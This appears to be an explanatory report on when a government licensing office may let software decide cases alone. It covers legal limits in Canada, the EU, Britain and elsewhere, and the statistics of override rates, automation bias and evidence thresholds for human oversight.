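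Finland's 2023 amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act take a similar approach but allow officials and software to share a case. An authority can automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. In the licensing office, an official could decide whether the old conviction matters and leave the rest to the system. The system must follow rules people wrote beforehand, which appears to exclude a model that learned its own criteria from past cases. The person must also be able to have a human reconsider the decision, unless it grants their request.

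### Canada sorts systems by impact

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* classifies systems by impact instead of discretion. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score determines which of four impact levels applies. The table summarises the 2023 version.

| Level | Likely impact | Can the system make the final decision? | Explanation | Outside experts | Who approves the system |
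|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes | General, published online | None | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes | Individual, with every refusal | At least one | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | No, a person must | Individual, with every refusal | At least one | Deputy head of the department |
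| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | No, a person must | Individual, with every refusal | At least two | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, kept the rule on final decisions. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at the two lower levels, and that departments record complaints and every human override. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

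The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to advice as well as decisions, including systems that only summarise a file for an official. The directive also covers pilots that affect real clients, but not tests whose results nobody uses, so shadow running would probably be exempt. The Canada Revenue Agency is outside the directive, even though tax is an obvious area for automation.

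The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores risk with 65 questions worth up to 169 points, and a system reaches Level III at 51% of the maximum. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for its safeguards can deduct 15% from its risk score. If the licensing office's system scored 90 points, or 53%, it would be at Level III, and an official would have to make every final decision. With the deduction, the score would fall to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system would be at Level II, where it could decide alone.

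The rule about who decides is firm, but a department can change which rule applies by improving its safeguards. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, though a department earns many of the points for plans and procedures, and the deduction doesn't depend on a measured error rate.

The questions about the decision and its impact carry only 60 of the 169 points. A decision with the highest possible score on both would still be at Level II unless the system scored about 26 more points for other risks, such as the data it uses. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which one is correct, which makes the system look safer if the question is about risk.

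The German and Canadian approaches can give opposite answers for the same office. The table assumes that each system's Canadian score matches the impact of its decisions.

| Decision | Needs judgement? | Impact | Can a system decide under section 35a? | Can it decide under Canada's directive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a licence when every listed condition holds | No | Low | Yes, if a law permits it | Yes |
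| Suspend a licence on the day the insurance lapses | No | High | Yes, if a law permits it | No, unless the check is too simple for the directive to cover |
| Waive a small late fee for a good reason | Yes | Low | No | Yes |
| Refuse someone who isn't "fit and proper" | Yes | High | No | No |

Canada's answer seems better for the late fee, because a wrong decision would harm hardly anyone and staff could easily refund the money. The suspension, by contrast, could put an electrician out of work overnight, yet section 35a would allow full automation because the rule leaves nothing to judge. The Canadian directive would normally require an official, but it excludes software that only applies a straightforward legal criterion, so it might not cover a program that compares an expiry date with today's date. Neither approach reliably protects people from a harsh rule that is easy to automate.

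### Automated decisions in European and British law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies as well as governments, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025), organisations can make such decisions in certain circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. More importantly for governments, EU or national law can also authorise these decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. An agency therefore often needs its legislature to authorise the decision, which is also the conclusion of the argument from authority.

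In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much organisations must explain about automated decisions. Rödl & Partner's *France* describes how the court had to balance people's right to information against the protection of trade secrets. Under the ruling, people are entitled to an understandable account of how an organisation used their data to reach a result, and a complicated formula isn't enough. A government office that buys a model should therefore make sure its contract gives it the information needed to explain a refusal.

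The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of Article 22, so organisations can now use most of the usual legal grounds for significant automated decisions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a disability benefits office would have less freedom than the licensing office. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026).

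The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and step in. The overseers need competence, training and authority, as *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes. The Act doesn't require a person to make each decision. It does provide a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025).

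The oversight duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, the main legal limits on automating benefit decisions in the EU come from the GDPR and national law.

### When advice becomes a decision

*When is a decision automated* argues that legal definitions of automated decisions fit poorly with practice because many systems assist officials without replacing them. Two court cases show how much can depend on the definition.

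SCHUFA, a private German company, predicts how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the predictions as scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that the score itself is an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank relies heavily on it to refuse credit.

The ruling concerned private lending, but Article 22 also applies to public bodies. If the licensing office is at the approval stage and officials accept 995 of every 1,000 refusals that the system proposes, a court might find that the system has been making the decisions. In law, the office would then have moved to automated action without passing a readiness gate. But the override rate would also be 0.5% if officials had examined every file carefully and found that the system was nearly always right.

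Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a criticism based on this ambiguity. Whether a person took part is a fairly objective question, but the influence of a score is uncertain and hard to prove, so the ruling could leave people with weaker protection. An office could make that influence easier to assess by recording how long officials spend on each file and how often they ask for more evidence.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the opposite problem in Australia. A tax official entered details into a template, and a computer generated a letter telling a taxpayer, Pintarich, that he could settle his debt with a lump sum that included interest. He paid it, but the tax office later told him he still owed interest. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that the letter wasn't a decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental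 process of reaching that conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" had to keep up with technology.

The SCHUFA ruling protected borrowers by widening the idea of a decision, while the Australian ruling narrowed it, and a taxpayer who had complied with the request in a letter lost out. If the licensing office renewed licences automatically without clear legal authority, it might later argue that no official had decided to renew them. Some Australian statutes prevent this by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own. A law authorising automated renewals should do the same, so that electricians can rely on their licences.

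### Does a human decision protect anyone?

Human decisions can also be opaque and inconsistent. One official might accept an old conviction and another might not, and neither may be able to explain the difference. A system that applies a written rule to everyone could give people clearer reasons and more equal treatment, so officials don't always explain themselves better than software. But this is a weaker argument against requiring legal authority, and it doesn't show that an applicant can get a fair hearing from a system that wasn't designed to understand her objection.

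Officials wrongly refuse 40 more people each year than the system would, but the office could reduce that number without letting the system refuse anyone. Whenever an official planned to refuse a licence that the system would grant, a second official would examine the file. The system would wrongly refuse only 10 deserving electricians, so it would flag at least 40 of the officials' 50 mistakes. If the second official corrected 30 of those, 20 wrongful refusals would remain. That is twice as many as the system would make alone, but officials would still make every refusal, and an electrician who objected could talk to one of them.

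A more serious objection is that a human signature may protect nobody. An official with two minutes for each proposed refusal could sign about 200 in a seven-hour day without calling a single applicant. This would satisfy a law requiring a human decision-maker but do very little for the electricians. Verfassungsblog (2025) raises the question of whether a human presence creates real accountability or is largely symbolic. The ICO found a similar problem when it examined recruitment software. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence showed that the employers were using them to make solely automated ones.

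Even an official who wants to intervene may be unable to. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes advisers who had the authority to override a system's classifications but often couldn't do so effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation.

Supporters of legal limits reply that the law already requires more than an official's signature. The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention (2025)* notes that, under EU guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), suggests judging a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. These standards are useful, but someone has to enforce them, and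 an applicant can't easily find out how long an official spent on her file.

Officials' time is better spent on people who may lose something. The licensing office doesn't need an official to glance at 60,000 simple renewals, and could use that time to call electricians before refusing them a licence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) also recommends fitting oversight to the risk, with more formal and robust processes for high-risk decisions and lighter ones elsewhere.

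People also need a way to reach an official after an automated decision. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has an "AI objection", which cancels the automated result and has a person reconsider the case without disadvantaging the objector. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues recommend this model in *Governing with AI* and report that only 35 countries have frameworks for redress when a government's AI system harms someone. But an objection can't restore weeks of work lost to a suspended licence, so it is better suited to errors such as a wrongly calculated fee.

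### Legal limits and performance gates together

An office can use both the legal view and the performance view because they address different questions. For each kind of outcome, the licensing office would ask whether the law allows a system to produce it alone. If so, the office would set an error limit and run the system in shadow before granting permission. A perfect record on renewals wouldn't be enough to let the system refuse anyone. Even if the law permitted automatic renewals, the office wouldn't let a system make them if it got one in ten wrong.

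Canada already partly combines the two. Levels III and IV require a human decision even when the system has a good record. For agents within the permitted range, the Government of Canada accepts that consistent performance may mean less remaining risk, though it still requires monitoring. It also tells departments to reassess an agent if the legal framework changes. But the performance part remains weak because a department can satisfy these rules without setting a maximum error rate.

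Evidence from the system can also help legislators decide whether a limit is still sensible. If two years of shadow running showed that officials refused five times as many deserving electricians as the system would have, the office should publish the result and could ask for a change in the law. Parliament might replace a vague test with a clear entitlement, or let the system decide some cases provided applicants had a right to a hearing first. Until the law changed, officials would have to keep making the refusals.

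## Does a record built with human reviewers carry over to automation?

Suppose the licensing office has spent a year at the approval stage, and officials changed only 2% of the renewals the system proposed. That 2% is the *override rate*, the share of a system's recommendations that human reviewers change or reject. It depends on how carefully officials check as well as on how often the system errs, so it does not show that the system is right 98% of the time and can renew licences by itself.

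### How good and poor systems get the same override rate

Careful officials catch errors that will go through once human review stops, so the office's final decisions make the system look better than it is. Less careful officials may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and a low override rate then reflects their inattention. Officials can also be too suspicious and change correct proposals.

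The invented figures below show how all three problems can produce the same rate over 10,000 proposals.

| | Good system, careful officials | Poor system, inattentive officials | Excellent system, suspicious officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 200 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrong proposals that officials correct | 180 | 180 | 9 |
| Right proposals that officials wrongly change | 20 | 20 | 191 |
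| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Wrong decisions with officials approving | 40 | 840 | 192 |
| Wrong decisions if the system acts alone | 200 | 1,000 | 10 |

In the first office, only 0.4% of final decisions are wrong, but removing the officials would make errors five times as common. In the second, officials catch only 160 of the system's errors and miss 820, so removing them would add just 160. The danger there is that the head of licensing believes the system errs in 2% of cases when it errs in 10%. The third office would make far fewer mistakes if its officials stopped changing the system's decisions.

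If *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the share of wrong proposals that officials correct and *f* the share of right proposals that they wrongly change, then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The office sees only the total, which many combinations of *e*, *d* and *f* could produce. For example, suppose a system gets 5% of files wrong, and officials catch 18% of its errors and never change a right answer. They would correct 0.9% of files (5% × 18%), so the system would meet a 1% limit on corrections under Weber and Taneja's promotion formula.

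### What people do with a wrong suggestion

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from an experiment with 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations who help people apply for food stamps in Los Angeles (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, *LLMs in social services*, 2026). The researchers gave them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across groups.

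The caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with the best chatbots got 76%. But in a comparison on 35 of the questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38% among people who saw no suggestion. On the four easy questions in that set, which at least three-quarters of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

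Caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was almost zero (0.04). Caseworkers reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and their agreement with it did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. If licensing officials behaved this way, their override rate would be about 30% whether the system was mediocre or perfect.

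The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even with a perfectly accurate chatbot, they got only 65% of hard questions right. Similarly, *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. An approval-stage record can therefore make a system look worse than it is.

The experiment was harder than most licensing work in one important way, because the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas a licensing official can open the insurance certificate and read the date. Some groups were also small, and only seven people saw the chatbot that was right 73% of the time.

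Reviewers may leave an AI's errors uncorrected even when the right answer is in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, while bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect.

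The design of a form can change the override rate. If a licensing official can approve a renewal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the rate will probably fall even if the system hasn't improved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, which would make the effort of the two choices more equal.

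### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, others stress officials' discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that the vast majority of the evidence shows people can't reliably provide any of these forms of oversight.

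Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrode the algorithms that advised them on releasing defendants, they often did so to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations can make the bias worse, because people may trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with an explanation.

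Part of the problem is that offices usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green argues that spotting these mistakes is harder than making the prediction in the first place. Green also argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm only when officials regularly overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green proposes assuming that human oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does. Researchers would first test the algorithm with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the officials who would use it. The agency would publish the evidence, get democratic approval and keep monitoring how officials respond to the algorithm. None of the policies Green reviewed required testing officials and the algorithm together before deployment.

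This is a strong argument against treating an official's approval as proof of accuracy. It is weaker as a prediction about simple renewals, because much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge cannot check against a document. Green also cites an evaluation of a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

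### Why the experiments disagree

Some experiments find no automation bias. In one pair, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But this design only tests whether people trust a machine more than a person. Licensing officials could trust the system no more than they trust a colleague and still miss most of its errors.

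The second of those experiments found a different problem, *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, similarly found that officers followed recommendations that matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect trust.

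At the licensing office, a single override rate could therefore hide unequal treatment. Officials might correct nearly every wrongful refusal of an electrician with a familiar name but let the same mistake stand for a recent immigrant. The office should calculate the rate separately for different groups of applicants and check whether the overrides were right.

Automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts doing work that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point had an estimated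 8.3% chance of following a wrong AI recommendation, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

Yet the Los Angeles caseworkers had four years' experience on average, and wrong suggestions misled them badly. One reason may be that they judged only about half of the questions to be typical of their daily work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Licensing officials who check familiar certificates may well do better than online workers, but nobody can infer from a published study what share of errors they would catch.

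Officials' behaviour may also change over months of use, which a short experiment can't capture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. The licensing office therefore has to measure its own officials' behaviour more than once.

### Hiding the system's answer

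Shadow running gives the cleanest evidence, provided that officials can't see the system's decisions. Where the system and an official decide an application differently, a senior official should judge which decision was right without knowing which one the system made. The senior official should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two decisions agree.

An office that skips this recheck will miss the errors that officials and the system both made. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 10,000 applications, and the senior official finds that the system was wrong in 180 and the officials in 120. Based on the disagreements alone, the system's error rate seems to be 1.8%. The senior official then rechecks 500 of the 9,700 agreements and finds that both were wrong in five, or 1%. That implies about 97 shared errors in all, so the system's error rate is closer to 2.8% and the officials'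 is about 2.2%. An estimate based on five errors is rough, but it is better than assuming there were no shared errors.

Shadow running normally ends when the approval stage begins, because officials then see every proposal. The office can keep part of the benefit with *blind double decisions*. It picks 2% of applications at random and sends each to two officials, one who sees the system's proposal and one who doesn't. This would add 2,000 decisions a year. At ten minutes each, they would take about 330 hours, a tenth of the time officials spend on approvals.

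Comparing officials who saw the system's proposals with officials who decided the same applications without them can show why officials miss errors. Suppose the proposals were wrong on 100 of the 2,000 applications, and officials who saw them corrected only 30, while those who didn't got 90 of the same 100 right. The files can't have been very hard, so the proposals must have misled the officials who saw them. If both groups had got about 30 right, the office would need better guidance or more documents for those cases.

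*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, used a related design. The researchers randomly chose the households for which social workers would see an algorithm's risk scores. They randomised whole households because the decision to investigate covers every child in the home. A licensing office should also keep repeat applications from the same electrician in one group, since an official may remember what the system proposed last time.

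A less demanding alternative is to have officials record their own decision before they see the proposal. Green cites evidence that this can improve how people use an algorithm. But it would take most of the ten minutes the approval stage was supposed to save, so the office would probably use it only for harder cases.

### Planting errors

Weber and Taneja recommend "periodic seeded checks" to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, but don't describe how to run them. The licensing office could take closed applications whose right answers it knows, give each a wrong proposal, and add them to the approval queue. Officials would know that checks happen but not which files are tests. The software would have to hold back the decisions on those files so that no electrician received a false letter.

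The office can use planted errors to estimate *d*, the missing number in the formula. Suppose officials have corrected 180 real errors in a year. If they catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 90%, and the system probably made about 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200 errors. If they catch 9 of the 50, the rate is 18%, and the system probably made about 1,000. Those are the good and poor systems in the table, which the override rate alone couldn't distinguish.

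The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Officials will easily spot a certificate that expired in 1987, but they are more likely to miss an issue date printed where the expiry date should be. Suppose they catch 180 real errors and 90% of the planted ones. The office will estimate that the system made 200 errors, but if officials caught only 45% of the real ones, the system actually made 400. The office should base its planted errors on the mistakes it found in shadow running, though it cannot plant a kind of mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

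### Reading override rates and response times

IMDA advises organisations to audit their human oversight by tracking override rates and response times. A low override rate may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping, and a short response time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's.

This last comparison is especially useful if the office assigns files at random. If one official then overrides 4% of proposals and another 0.3%, the files are unlikely to explain the difference. But the office can't tell from these rates which official is right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and recommends reviewing actual cases alongside the statistics. A minimum override rate would encourage officials to change correct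 proposals to meet it.

Response times are just as ambiguous. An official who takes 20 seconds may have learned where to look, or may have stopped opening the certificate. A normal time doesn't by itself show that officials are catching errors. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with chatbot suggestions and 38 seconds without them, yet wrong suggestions misled them.

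These figures are therefore best used as warning signs. They take almost no effort to collect, and a sudden change gives the office a reason to plant more test errors or recheck more approvals. If the override rate halves in the month after a staff cut, the head of licensing should suspect that reviewers are overloaded before concluding that the system has improved.

### Keeping officials able to judge

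Officials' judgement may become a weaker check the longer an approval stage lasts. The Government of Canada's guide warns that people who keep handing decisions to agents can lose knowledge and skill, and become slower to notice when something is wrong. When their workload is heavy, they may start treating recommendations as decisions. The guide gives no figures for how quickly this happens.

Loss of skill can also distort a readiness gate that compares officials' error rate with the system's. Suppose officials got 0.5% of simple renewals wrong before the approval stage, and the system gets 1% wrong. After two years of approving proposals, the officials are out of practice and get 1.5% wrong on their own. An office that promised to automate only when the system made fewer mistakes than officials could now go ahead, even though the system hasn't improved. To avoid this, the office should keep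 the original 0.5% as its standard unless the work has become harder.

The Canadian guide advises departments to have human experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. They may then need to retrain the people or the agent. Blind double decisions could provide this comparison and also give officials practice. Split among ten officials, the 2,000 extra files would come to about four a week each. That is enough for a regular comparison, but perhaps too few to keep a new recruit in practice, let alone train one. The office would probably need to give new staff several months of unassisted work first.

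### What the approval record can support

Confirmed corrections set a minimum for the system's error rate. If officials corrected 180 proposals out of 10,000 and a recheck shows that they were right each time, the system was wrong at least 1.8% of the time. That evidence alone would be enough for an office with a 1% limit to refuse to automate. But ten confirmed corrections wouldn't show that the system met the limit, because officials might have missed hundreds of other errors.

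The record also helps identify *kinds* of error. Thirty corrections involving the same insurer would reveal that its certificates were being misread, even if officials had missed another hundred such errors.

To claim that the error rate is *below* a limit, the office needs blind comparisons on the same kinds of case that it plans to automate. A good catch rate on realistic planted errors would support the claim but couldn't establish it. If officials have only ever approved proposals they could see, the office should go back to shadow running for a while before it removes those officials from the process.

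Even blind comparisons test only the system's decisions. They don't show whether it will send a letter twice, or whether some electricians will submit forged certificates once they learn that nobody looks. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for businesses, addresses this with a stage between approval and full autonomy, in which the agent acts alone and people check a random sample afterwards. If the licensing office rechecked 12 of its 240 automatic renewals each day, at ten minutes a file, the work would take two hours a day and provide the office's first direct evidence about automated action. The officials should recheck each file from the documents, without seeing what the system decided.

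## How much evidence a gate needs

If the licensing office rechecks 12 automatic renewals every working day and finds no mistakes for a month, it will have about 250 clean files. But a system that wrongly renews one licence in 100 would still get through 250 files without a mistake about 8% of the time. The lower the error rate the office wants to rule out, the more files it needs to check.

### When checkers find no errors

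Suppose the head of licensing will let the system act alone only if it makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000. A *serious error* here means renewing the licence of someone who is uninsured or has an open disciplinary case. Staff check *n* cases chosen at random and find no serious errors. If the true rate were *p*, and the cases were independent, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the office needs that chance to be 5% or less:

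(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a rate of one in 1,000, this gives 2,995 cases. Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. A window of 1,000 cases, the size used earlier to illustrate Weber and Taneja's promotion formula, could at best rule out a rate of about 3 in 1,000.

| Serious-error rate to rule out | Cases needed if none is a serious error | Cases needed if one is | Time to check the cases if none is, at ten minutes each |
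|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 470 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | 5,000 hours |

Before it starts, the office has to decide how many cases to check and how many errors to allow. A team that can stop whenever the figures look good will pass a bad system more than 5% of the time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts, is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 but is weak evidence about rarer harms. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to produce a clean result as one that does so once in 2,000.

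A test of 2,995 cases with no errors allowed will also fail most good systems. A system that makes a serious error once in 2,000 cases has half the error rate the limit allows, but only a 22% chance of passing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends choosing a number of test cases that limits both the risk of failing a good system and the risk of passing a bad one. To give the system in this example about an 80% chance of passing, the licensing office would have to check roughly 19,400 cases and allow up to 12 serious errors. Simple renewals would supply that many cases in four months, but checking them would take over 3,200 hours.

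An overall figure can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose 5% of applicants trained abroad, and the office wants the same assurance for them as for everyone else. It needs 2,995 of their files, which means waiting for about 59,900 applications, or seven months' work. Staff could save time by checking every file from this group and only a sample of the rest, but that wouldn't shorten the wait. Old files could shorten it if the office has kept the documents as they first arrived.

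The formula also assumes that each case is a separate test. If one large employer sends in 500 renewals with the same insurance certificate attached, those files are closer to one test of certificate reading than to 500. Simple renewals arrive at about 240 a day, so the office could collect 2,995 in under three weeks. A sample from such a short period may miss the rush before a deadline or an insurer's yearly redesign. Drawing the same number of files from a whole year takes no more work to check and covers more of what can go wrong.

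### When the reference decisions are wrong

All these figures hold only if the checkers know the right answer. If the office compares the system with reference decisions, 5% of which are wrong, a perfect system will agree with them only 95% of the time, while a system that copies the officials' mistakes will agree 100% of the time and be wrong in 5% of cases.

Even a small error rate in the reference decisions matters when the limit is strict. Officials get 0.5% of simple renewals wrong, so a perfect system would disagree with them on about 15 of 2,995 files. A senior official would have to judge each disagreement, as in shadow running.

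Answer keys made by software can be much worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that the outcomes in an AI-built key differed from adjudicated decisions in 18 of 60 cases. In one case, the key's answer was to approve an application because it met a rule on transformer capacity, but the adjudicated decision was to reject it under an eligibility clause in a later regulation. A licensing office could make the same mistake if it built its key from the insurance rule and missed a newer rule on training.

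Official-looking records can also be wrong. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tests legal rules written as software, partly by comparing their results with Korean companies' own statements about whether they count as small or medium-sized. The rules and statements disagreed in 11% of cases, and without the companies' certificates there was no way to tell which was wrong. Two people who read the statements separately agreed on 352 of the 353 that both could classify. Checkers can therefore agree almost perfectly on how to read a record even when the record is wrong.

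Some files have no answer that everyone accepts. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) labelled case notes by whether they were relevant to tracking a client's progress. Its first author found some notes hard to label and had to consult two co-authors who worked at the agency. If three senior licensing officials disagree on 60 of 2,995 files, the disputed files make up 2% of the total, which is 20 times the office's limit for serious errors. Whether the system passes then depends mostly on how the office counts those files. The office would do better to work out what they have in common and keep sending files of that kind to officials.

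### Why appeals undercount mistakes

Counting successful appeals can miss most wrongful refusals, though it may be less work for an office than checking the decisions itself. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1% of 100,000 applications, and 5% of those 1,000 people appeal successfully. The appeals reveal 50 errors, or 0.05% of cases, so an office relying on them would underestimate its rate of wrongful refusals by a factor of 20.

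The trend can mislead as well. If the office doubled its wrongful refusals to 2,000 and made the appeal form harder to find, so that only 2.5% of those people won an appeal, the count would still be 50. People who appeal are also likely to have more time, confidence or professional help than those who give up. Appeals can't measure the errors of a system that only renews, since nobody appeals against a mistaken renewal.

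Successful appeals still give the office a minimum number of errors and show what kinds it makes. To estimate the error rate, staff have to recheck a random sample of refusals, including those nobody challenged. If the office refused 5,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly, rechecking 300 refusals would take 50 hours and find about 60 mistakes.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Rechecking works when the file contains the answer, such as the date an insurance policy expired, but not when the decision rests on a prediction. If the office refuses an electrician because of an old theft conviction, nobody will learn whether she would have stolen from a customer.

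Suppose 1,000 electricians with old convictions apply for licenses. Officials license 900, and 18 of those later face a serious complaint. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 refused applicants might have faced one too, so the rate for the whole group could be anything from 1.8% to 11.8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same kind of range for AI answers that nobody has checked. Checking a random sample of those answers can narrow the range, but the licensing officials can't do the same because the refused electricians have done no licensed work to check.

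This makes it hard to judge a system that would have licensed some of those 100 people. Shadow running would show that the system disagreed with officials, and a senior official could say which decision looked better, but neither would show what those electricians would have done if licensed.

If the office assigns files at random, it can compare lenient and strict officials to estimate how often licensing borderline applicants leads to complaints. Suppose lenient officials license 95 of every 100 applicants and see three complaints, while strict officials license 85 and see two. If the lenient officials license everyone the strict ones would, the ten extra licences led to about one extra complaint. That suggests a complaint rate of around 10% for borderline applicants, though measuring it well would take thousands of files. The office can't use this comparison to learn about applicants whom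 every official refuses. It could learn about them by giving some of them supervised licences, but this would put their customers at risk.

### Weighing errors and comparing the system with staff

With a single error rate, a misspelt name on a letter counts as much as a licence issued to an uninsured electrician. The office could weight each kind of error, but the choice of weights can determine the result. In this invented comparison, each side handles the same 10,000 files.

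| | System | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt names | 100 | 30 |
| Uninsured electricians licensed | 2 | 12 |
| Total if an uninsured licence counts as 5 misspellings | 110 | 90 |
| Total if it counts as 50 | 200 | 630 |

The officials do better than the system with the lower weight but much worse with the higher one. The office should therefore choose the weights before it sees the results. It also needs a separate limit for the worst errors, because otherwise a system could make up for issuing several licences to uninsured applicants by avoiding minor errors such as misspelled names.

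*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing business agents, requires an agent to pass every repeated trial of the cases that test safety, its authority and when it should decline to act. For ordinary rules, a pass rate such as 95% is enough, though this is only a rough guide when there are few test cases. Even a perfect score is limited evidence of safety if the test set is small. If an office drew 60 cases at random and the agent passed them all, its failure rate could still be nearly 5%.

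The office also has to choose between a fixed error limit and a promise that the system will be no worse than current staff. Testing staff and the system on the same files makes good use of the evidence, because only files that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* uses this method, called McNemar's test, to compare old and new versions of an agent. Suppose staff get 15 of 3,000 renewals wrong and the system gets 6 different ones wrong. If the two were equally accurate, the system would have at least this large an advantage by chance about 4% of the time. With 5 errors against 2 on 1,000 files, the figure is 23%, so the smaller test is only weak evidence that the system is more accurate.

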